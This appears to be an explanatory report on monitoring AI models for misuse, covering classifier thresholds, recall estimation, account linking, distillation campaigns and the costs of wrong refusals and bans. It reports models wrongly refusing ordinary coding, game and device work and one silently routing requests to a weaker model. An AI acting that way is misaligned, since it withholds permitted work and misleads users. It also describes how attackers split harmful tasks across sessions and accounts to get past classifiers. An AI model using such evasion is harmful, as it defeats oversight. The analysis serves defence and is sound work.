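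The examples must also come from the same distribution as live traffic. A limit on false alarms depends only on harmless requests, and most people who send those aren't reacting to the monitor. Attackers can change their requests after a refusal, so a limit on misses is much less reliable.

A fixed rate also doesn't adjust for how common harm is. At 0.05%, the company gets about 50,000 false flags a day whether there are 1,000 harmful exchanges or 10. In a related method, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks while keeping wrong refusals within set limits for three groups of harmless requests. For multi-turn conversations, for instance, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrong refusals by no more than 0.5 percentage points.

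### Why thresholds go stale

A threshold can stop working when the company updates the model, even if the monitor stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set activation probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with its next version. In 18 comparisons across 16 updates of public models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

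Checking the AUC, a common measure, would not have revealed this, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Here it is the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, and it never changed by more than 0.0058. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold 2.33 above their mean flags 1% of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3, the order stays the same, but the threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

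If the company has kept the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, it can easily fix this by running them through the new model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim found that this brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in their first group. The stored prompts need protection from tampering, because when 1% of them were harmful, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold also does not measure recall, which the company can check only with labelled harmful prompts.

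*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that safety classifiers built on embeddings can collapse after a shift of only 1% to 2%, and it recommends retraining them with every model update. However, its experiments shifted the embeddings artificially, while Shire and Kim used real model releases and found the ranking almost intact. A company can check both the ranking and the false-positive rate after each update to see whether the ranking has worsened or only the false-positive rate has changed.

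Changes in traffic can also make a threshold outdated. If harm becomes ten times as common, a score that used to mean a 2% probability of harm now means about 17%, so the threshold should be lower under the cost rule. New kinds of attack can also score lower than familiar ones, so the detector misses more of them. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of chatbot requests and tested it on later ones from 2023. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Lowering the threshold may catch some of these attacks, but it won't help if they score no higher than ordinary requests.

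Before deploying a repaired monitor, a company should test it on cases not used in the repair. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes accepting an update only if recall and wrong refusals both stay within set tolerances of their earlier levels. If no update passes, the company labels more cases, up to a fixed budget, and retrains the underlying classifier only as a last resort.

### Misses that nobody labels

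Such a test needs a figure for recall, which is hard to get when people read only flagged exchanges. The company then knows only about the harmful exchanges it caught, so its measured recall is always 100%, even if a new kind of attack escapes the classifier completely.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a medical version, known as verification bias, to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If only patients who look ill get the definitive test, nobody learns how many of the others had the disease. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) recommends also selecting some cases at random, so that which cases get labeled depends only on the model's predictions and chance.

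Estimating the recall of a language model's monitor requires reading some exchanges that the monitor did not flag. A random sample would contain almost no harmful exchanges, so the company can sample high-scoring exchanges more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses such stratified sampling to estimate the recall of moderation on Reddit.

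The estimate may still be rough. Suppose the million highest-scoring unflagged exchanges in the earlier example contain 80 of the 100 misses. Reading a random 25,000 of them would turn up two misses on average, each representing 40. Finding two is consistent with anything from about 10 to 290 misses in that group, and so with a recall between 76% and 99%, even before counting misses in the rest of the traffic.

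A language model can label many more cases than people can. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has used a language model to label content every day for more than a year to estimate how often users see forbidden content. Pinterest's enforcement models help choose the sample, but every item has some chance of selection, and the estimate corrects for the unequal chances. The estimate therefore does not depend on where Pinterest sets its flagging thresholds.

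The labelling model makes false positives too. If 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. Dobi and colleagues can correct the total with

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

With a measured rate of 0.19%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true rate is (0.19 − 0.1) ÷ (90 − 0.1), or 0.1%. This correction works much less well when only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate would then be ten times the rate the company wants to measure, so people would have to check the flagged exchanges.

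Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week without new human labels. They used the detector's own labels for the latest requests, flagged or not, as if they were correct. This reduced misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It worked because attacks in the data changed gradually, so the detector could recognise most new ones from their similarity to older ones. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it, and they acknowledge that this retraining fails on completely new attacks.

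For those, they built a separate monitor that tests whether the wording of a suspicious request makes a model answer other questions it should refuse. It caught some attacks that the retrained detector had missed, but its false-positive rate was 1%, which would mean a million false flags a day on 100 million daily exchanges. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to alert human analysts to possible new threats rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

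## Finding probing spread over many requests and accounts

A classifier that judges each exchange alone can miss a harmful project if every request in it looks acceptable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was writing malware with Claude's help. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work among smaller sessions.

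A request that looks acceptable can still be slightly more typical of probing than of ordinary use. Suppose accounts that are probing send a certain kind of request 1.02 times as often as ordinary accounts do. Statisticians call this factor a likelihood ratio. If one account in 100,000 is probing, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 against any particular account, and a single such request barely changes them. But the factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply. After 1,000 requests that each favour probing by 1.02, the combined factor is

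1.02^1,000 ≈ 400 million,

and the odds are now about 4,000 to 1 that the account is probing.

### When requests are not independent

Suppose a call centre has a program that summarises customers' phone calls by sending the same template 10,000 times, with a different call pasted in each time. Suppose also that the template is 1.02 times as likely to come from someone probing the model as from an ordinary user. The factor for all 10,000 requests together should still be close to 1.02, because somebody wrote the template once and the other 9,999 copies add almost no evidence about why they wrote it. Multiplying the factors for each request would give about 10^86, and the call centre would wrongly look like a near-certain attacker.

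Even slight dependence between requests greatly weakens the evidence. If every pair among 1,000 requests has a correlation of 0.01, the requests contain about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the combined factor falls from 400 million to about 6. Requests from one account usually have a lot in common, because most people keep using a model for the same few jobs. A company therefore has to compare an account's history with complete histories from harmless customers, including those who automate thousands of requests a day, instead of just multiplying the scores.

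### Keeping and comparing a history

Stateful detection began mainly as a defence for image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, but an attacker who sees only the classifier's answers may need thousands of attempts with nearly identical pictures to find them. In 2020 Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed storing each account's recent pictures and flagging the account if a new picture is too similar to several earlier ones. By 2023 other researchers had shown that such defences were not yet secure against attackers who adapted to them.

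A monitor for a language model can make the same comparison with embeddings. Ten million daily requests form about 50 trillion pairs, so the monitor first groups requests with nearby embeddings and compares requests only within each group.

Comparing requests for similarity is good for detecting repetition, such as someone rewording a refused request or sending thousands of variations on one prompt. It is less useful against a harmful project split into different tasks, because the parts may have little wording or even subject matter in common. To detect such a project, a model has to read the requests together and judge what they would accomplish in combination.

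### A test on simulated users

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this kind of monitor in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), first published in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.

The researchers needed questions that a safe model refuses, because nobody has a reason to split up a question the model will answer directly. Existing tests didn't provide them. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered, rather than refused, more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading set on hazardous knowledge. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite such questions to be more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept those that several strong, less guarded models answered identically, that Claude refused, and that two weaker models usually got wrong. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. The researchers treated the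 answer the strong models agreed on as correct, so some of the answers may be wrong.

The test confirmed that splitting a task can defeat a model's refusals. GPT-5 gave the expected answer to 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, but the best splitting method raised this to 50.6%.

To detect such users, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that scores every request in a user's history with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They fine-tuned the classifier on a fifth of the test's own attacks and harmless requests. The monitor keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring requests, which a model reads together before it decides whether to block the user. Keeping only the latest requests would use no more storage, but older evidence would be lost as the user sent new ones.

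The table gives each detector's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Judging single requests | Judging a user's most suspicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The history helped the larger model much more, probably because finding a common purpose in 30 requests takes more reasoning than spotting a dangerous phrase. But even an AUC of 0.86 is too low for automatic bans. If the scores of harmful and harmless users were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless users would catch only about 21% of harmful ones.

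The results may understate how well the method works on ordinary customers, because the simulated harmless users also asked about hazardous subjects. But the test made detection easier in other ways, because the fine-tuned classifier had seen attacks of the same kind, none of the harmless users behaved like the call centre, and the test assumed the provider could trace all of a person's requests to that person.

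Detection became harder as harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history, and false positives rose significantly. Multiplying the factors for every request has the same weakness. If 1,000 requests each favour probing by a factor of 1.02 and another 1,000 in the same history each have a factor of 0.98, the combined factor is only 0.67, which slightly favours innocence. It therefore makes sense to select the most suspicious requests before judging the user. But this selection can make innocent users look suspicious, since almost any long history contains 30 requests that look odd out of context.

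### Linking accounts

If the 1,000 requests in the first example came from ten accounts, each account's factor would be only 1.02^100, or about 7. To recover the full evidence, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together.

Likelihood ratios can also help identify accounts run by the same operator. Suppose 20% of account pairs with a common operator share a payment card, compared with one in a million unrelated pairs. A shared card then multiplies the odds of a common operator by 200,000. Suppose a shared network address multiplies them by another 500. If the odds were 10 million to 1 against a common operator beforehand, the two matches make them 10 to 1 in favour, again assuming independence.

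If an employer pays for the accounts its staff use in one office, those accounts would match on both. Linking them would be correct, but the link would show only that they have a common operator, not that the operator is doing anything wrong.

Timing can also link accounts. The monitor counts each account's requests in short intervals to find accounts whose traffic rises and falls together, or a new account that continues where a banned one stopped. It has to subtract the normal daily pattern first, because traffic from two unrelated offices in the same city drops at lunchtime.

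Links can also form chains. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, a simple program puts all three in one group. A university's address could then connect thousands of strangers. Giving less weight to features that many accounts share reduces this problem, as does requiring at least two kinds of match.

The provider then scores the whole group. Anthropic lists three signs of distillation: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that would be especially valuable for training a model. The call centre shows the first two signs as clearly as any distiller, so the provider has to judge by the content. That can mislead too, because some legitimate companies send the same kind of content as distillers. Anthropic says DeepSeek's targets included tasks in which Claude grades answers against a set of criteria, but companies that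 use judge models, such as Netflix, also send such tasks in bulk.

Sometimes no single exchange shows the purpose of the requests. In April 2026 Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks. The system prompt resembled that of an ordinary role-play service, but the wider operation revealed the deception because it advertised its members as human.

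All of this depends on being able to link the requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues concluded in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026) that a provider that cannot link an attacker's requests cannot reliably stop a task split across them while keeping wrong refusals low, unless it has further evidence or controls, such as reliable proof of identity.

### Anthropic's account of three distillation campaigns

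On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through resellers. The table shows what Anthropic says each company wanted and how it identified them.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Signals that Anthropic names |
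|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
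| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account. The programmer in the fictional log record, who made 46 requests in an hour, would reach that in two working days at the same rate. A per-account volume limit would therefore have been a poor way to find these campaigns.

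The evidence in the last column supports different conclusions. Identical patterns and shared payments suggest that one operator controlled the accounts, but they don't identify the operator. Metadata that leads to named employees is much better evidence of the operator's identity, if Anthropic read it correctly. Concluding that the company used the answers for training requires a further inference. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic supports this inference by pointing out that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This fits distillation, but a reseller whose customers wanted the latest model might do the same.

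One reseller network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Linking accounts by network alone would have grouped those customers with the distillers. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies had observed the same operators on their own services. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also uses these cases to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

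### How the accused responded

Neither The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) nor Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) includes a reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba did not respond to the state-run Global Times before it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused in September.

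After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce issued a statement responding to US accusations that the company had distilled American models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the statement as a flat denial and an argument that distillation is widespread in both countries.

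Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other US security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been systematically extracting American models' abilities since 2024. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless the next day, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

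Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate and uses it on its own models. The dispute is over whether these companies did it with false accounts and without permission, and common use of the technique doesn't settle that. The agencies' warning gives Anthropic's claims some support, but it may not be independent evidence, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

### Later campaigns

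OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. According to The Tech Portal, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek and others were disguising their distillation. Anthropic mentions a Google report from earlier in 2026 on the practice. The three companies have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Sharing could help a provider recognise an operator whose activity looks normal in that provider's traffic alone, although Anthropic believes that US competition law makes sharing difficult.

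In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had found campaigns by seven Chinese companies and published volume figures for five. These figures cover periods of different lengths, so the table also gives a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
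|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures are far higher than February's, but part of the increase may come from better detection. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account on average. According to Exame, Anthropic linked the accounts because they shared one fixed prompt for extracting Claude's reasoning. The prompt's content also suggested a purpose, since it made Claude write out reasoning that could serve as training data. A shared prompt alone would not have shown this, because all the accounts of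 a call centre would share one too.

Other campaigns were harder to recognise from the requests. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The network it used had 5,380 accounts, so each account would have sent only five or six requests a day if the traffic was spread evenly. Real customers wrote the requests, so no classifier could have recognised distillation from one coding question. Anthropic had to rely on evidence about the accounts and how they were connected.

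Attribution becomes harder when several companies use the same reseller. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's main group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who assumed that each network served only one company would have attributed all of these requests to Alibaba.

Account linking can't detect a company that never contacts the provider. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The conversations came from users of outside apps and routing services, who may not have known that anyone was selling their conversations. Anthropic's own logs would show ordinary customer use.

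Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together instead of one at a time. It also asks some users to prove their identity. Users now see a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text. Summarising the reasoning works even if Anthropic has failed to link the accounts.

### Biology accounts with unknown intent

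In September 2026 Anthropic also described five cases in which it had banned accounts over biological research that could help someone develop weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic says, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

The first investigation began in May, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

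The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so a review of each exchange on its own would have ended there. Anthropic investigated further because of the institute and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available, hid their location, and used a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

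In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all of it took place on weaker models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and planning. The remaining cases involved a grant application on poxviruses and two projects on toxins. The classifiers allowed most of this work because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts doing research that could also lead to medicines.

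Anthropic therefore acted without knowing what the scientists intended. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, drawing on New York Times reporting, concludes that a sensitive topic combined with concealment was enough for Anthropic to act. The formal reason for the bans in both toxin cases was the use of Claude from an unsupported region, so Anthropic did not have to prove anything about the research.

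Concealment can be weak evidence of harmful intent. Anyone who uses Claude from a country where it is unavailable has to hide their location, whether they are designing a weapon or writing a thesis. If harmful and harmless users in that country are equally likely to hide it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a hidden location does not help distinguish them. Hiding the subject of the research is more informative. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. But scientists also keep unpublished work vague to stop competitors from copying it.

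Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot separate good from bad uses of such research, and that providers should offer their models' most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science. A rule that flagged users only for their affiliation and hidden location would therefore mostly catch people doing ordinary research.

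## What false positives cost users and providers

The harm from a false positive depends mostly on how the company responds to the flag. The mildest response is for an employee to read the exchange. The company can also refuse the request, answer it with a weaker model, temporarily limit the account, ban it, or report its owner to the police.

### Human review

Reviewing a flagged exchange takes up the reviewer's time and takes away some of the user's privacy, usually without the user noticing. When harm is very rare, nearly all flags are on harmless exchanges, so reviewers mostly read the conversations of people who have broken no rule. These conversations are often unusually private. A monitor for violent content will flag a novelist's murder scene, but also someone's account of being afraid of a partner.

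People who expect a stranger to read their words may decide not to write them. Evidence for this comes from studies of government surveillance. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about surveillance by US intelligence. Views dropped immediately, and the long-term trend also changed. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, found that Google searches also fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

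It is legal to read about terrorism, so the loss of at least some of those views was harmful. But both studies compare behaviour before and after a news event, and other news could have affected the figures. An AI company also has less power over its users than a government does, but people tell a chat assistant things they would never type into a search box, so self-censorship could be worse there. If worried users stop raising a subject, flags on that subject fall, and the company may wrongly conclude that misuse has declined.

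### Refusals

In October 2026, developers complained that Claude was refusing ordinary work on games and software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* describes refusals in the middle of a game's development, and others involving developers' own anti-cheat software and security reviews. A refusal midway through development can waste the work already done, because a half-finished program may be useless.

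False positives are more likely to interrupt coding agents because they send many requests for one task. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, and an agent needs 200 requests to finish a task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 10%.

Some of the October refusals may have been deliberate. Users circulated what they said was a new rule that Claude must not recreate a specific existing game, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. If the rule is real, refusing to copy a game is correct under Anthropic's policy, and only a refusal to build an original game is a false positive. A company that forbids more can therefore refuse far more requests without raising its measured false-positive rate, even though users go without what they asked for in either case.

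A refusal can also leave someone worse off than before they started. BuzzArena's *Ils supprimaient la publicité de leur TV Xiaomi avec Claude* describes a journalist who used Claude Code to install software that removes advertising from his LG television. The installation removed his administrator access. When he asked Claude to restore it, Opus 5.5 refused and offered to switch to Opus 4.8, which then stopped at a file with "root" in its name.

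### Hidden fallback

A fallback at least gives the user an answer, but a user who doesn't know about the switch can't judge how far to trust that answer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. It disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that AI researchers objected, including Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai. Howard argued that the company with the best model should restrict its own use of it for frontier research and leave everyone else free to use it.

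The next day Anthropic apologised and said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. It kept the restriction, partly because its terms forbid using Claude to build competing systems and partly to stop foreign adversaries from improving their AI. The company says most coding and machine-learning work is unaffected. Affected researchers still get the weaker model, but they can now see when this happens and use something else.

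According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, developers whose security work the company's monitors flag as suspicious may get answers from the older GPT-5.2. A statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* said that OpenAI planned to notify users of this switch in every version of Codex, its coding tool. At least some users must therefore have been getting the older model without being told.

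A hidden fallback looks exactly like quality decay to such a user. The chosen model seems to reason less carefully and make more mistakes, but only on some days or some projects. It is natural to reword the request and try again, but people who are probing do the same, so a harmless user may attract further flags.

Hidden fallbacks also distort the company's own measurements of quality. Suppose 90% of coding requests are easy and the main model succeeds on 82% of them. The other 10% are hard, and it succeeds on 62% of those, for an overall success rate of 80%. The company then makes its classifier more sensitive, and half of the hard requests fall back to a weaker model that succeeds on only 42% of them. The overall success rate drops to 79%, even though the main model hasn't changed.

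| How analysts treat the flagged requests | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| No requests flagged | 80.0% |
| Count the fallback answers as the main model's | 79.0% |
| Leave the flagged requests out | 80.9% |

The model appears to have become either worse or better depending on how analysts treat the flagged requests. Leaving them out removes hard requests from the average, which makes the model look better than it is. The company needs to record which model wrote each answer and why. It can then have the main model answer a random sample of the flagged requests, without releasing the answers, to measure how much the fallback lowers quality.

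Outside testers had no such records in the first days of Fable 5, so anyone who compared it with a rival's model on AI research tasks may have unknowingly graded a weaker Claude.

### Temporary limits

A company can also temporarily suspend an account or throttle it, which means accepting fewer requests from it per minute. Someone typing questions by hand may barely notice throttling, but it can make an automated overnight job fail. If the company doesn't record why it throttled the account, these failures look like a fault in its servers.

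Suspension is riskier for a business that serves its customers through a shared account with the provider, because one user's traffic can cause the whole business to lose access. If the business sends safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only that user's access to its models with advanced hacking abilities, after human review and warnings.

Suppose a business has 1,000 harmless users, each with a 0.1% chance per month of wrongly triggering a suspension. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given month is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Without user identifiers, all 1,000 then lose access. If the business supplies identifiers, only the users who trigger a suspension lose access, an average of one a month.

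### Bans

In April 2026 Anthropic closed more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina. Pato Molina, the firm's chief technology officer, said that staff lost their integrations and conversation histories and that the firm had no idea which rule it had broken (NDTV, *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*). He could appeal only by filling in a Google Form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and Molina wrote that the ban had apparently been a false positive.

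According to the notice Molina published, automated systems had detected many signs of a violation and employees had reviewed them. If so, human review did not prevent the mistake. Reviewers who see only the signals that triggered a flag, and not the customer's ordinary work, may just confirm the flag. Molina credited his complaint on X with getting the accounts back. If he is right, a firm without an audience would have waited longer.

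On 23 October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher who posts as log4j, about two days after the researcher published a series of posts about taking full control of their own Samsung television. The email gave only "Cyber Abuse" as the reason and included a button for appeals, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026). The researcher claims to have lost about $500 and says they used OpenAI's tools only to reverse-engineer software (take apart a finished program to see how it works), never to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

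IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied that nobody should be banned simply for reverse-engineering a device, that the blocks were largely accidental, and that OpenAI was fixing the problem. His reply is good evidence that OpenAI's monitors make this kind of mistake. It doesn't establish that they made it in this case, because OpenAI has not confirmed which activity led to the ban, and the ban may have been unrelated to the television.

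Other users tell similar but unverified stories. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026), a developer says that OpenAI banned him in June for testing the security of his own team's app, then rejected his appeal. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a student writes that a fault on 5 June closed many accounts at once and that OpenAI had already apologised to other users and restored theirs. These posts are weak evidence of how often such errors happen, because people who deserved a ban can also claim to be innocent. But the posts give an idea of what users can lose. The student, for example, reports losing access to notes from months of study.

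Providers lose customers to false positives, often knowledgeable ones. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, security worker chasepd describes losing access to Claude's website, desktop app and API at once, then finding cheaper competitors. log4j has been buying computers to run open-weight models at home. Matt Brown, a security consultant who has run into similar restrictions, told IBTimes UK that they were pushing him towards his own hardware and other models. A provider can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer. It also loses examples of harmless security work, which it needs to train a classifier not to flag such work.

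A provider may also have a financial incentive to ban too few accounts, because every ban, correct or not, ends a subscription. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) reports calculations that the newspaper Vedomosti made from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Vedomosti estimated that people who broke the access rules, such as resellers and users in unsupported countries, brought in $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion from January to September 2026, or 5% to 7% of total revenue. Anthropic explains that these accounts keep paying until it finds them, which takes time.

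### Why appeals do not measure the false-positive rate

Anthropic publishes counts of its bans and appeals every half-year. It reported 1.1 million bans for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025, 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic's July 2026 update). The last two columns are calculated from the rounded figures.

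| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

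Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period, and Anthropic gives no reason. The two oldest reports describe bans only as enforcement of its Usage Policy, while the two from 2026 also mention the terms of service and unsupported regions. That may make the older and newer counts hard to compare, but the wording had already changed before the rise. Anthropic's user base has grown, and some resellers run thousands of accounts, so growth and mass registrations may both have contributed. Without a breakdown of the reasons for the bans, nobody can tell how much.

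The number of successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Nine in ten appeals failed, but some of those may have come from people who really did break the rules, and the table doesn't show which appeals deserved to succeed. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026), a widely read complaint, nonetheless treats the failures as proof that appealing is almost pointless.

Appeals don't show how many bans were wrong, because the owners of about 96.5% of the accounts banned in the last period didn't appeal. Some of them had broken the rules, and others may have opened a new account or gone to a competitor. If 10.6% of all bans were mistaken, the same share as among appealed bans, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the number was only 42,000. The true number is probably between these, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but it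 could fall outside the range because reviewers also make mistakes.

Calculating the false-positive rate would require the number of harmless accounts, even with an exact count of wrong bans. If there were 100 million harmless accounts, the two counts above would give rates of 0.04% and 1.2%.

Anthropic could estimate the share of bans that are wrong by having new reviewers examine a random sample of banned accounts, whether or not the owners had appealed. If they found mistakes in 50 of 1,000 accounts, the estimate would be 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The reviewers would need to see more than the original flag, or they might repeat the original mistake.

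### Reports to the police

A company that wrongly flags a user can restore a banned account but can't undo a police visit. OpenAI gives this as a reason for caution, saying that an unannounced visit can be distressing and that reports to the police raise privacy concerns (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). Its caution may have had terrible consequences in the Tumbler Ridge case.

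In June 2025 OpenAI's monitors flagged a ChatGPT account for misuse connected with violence. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the police. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* (2026). The leaders decided against it. In February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

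OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI says it found no credible or imminent planning in the account. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press.

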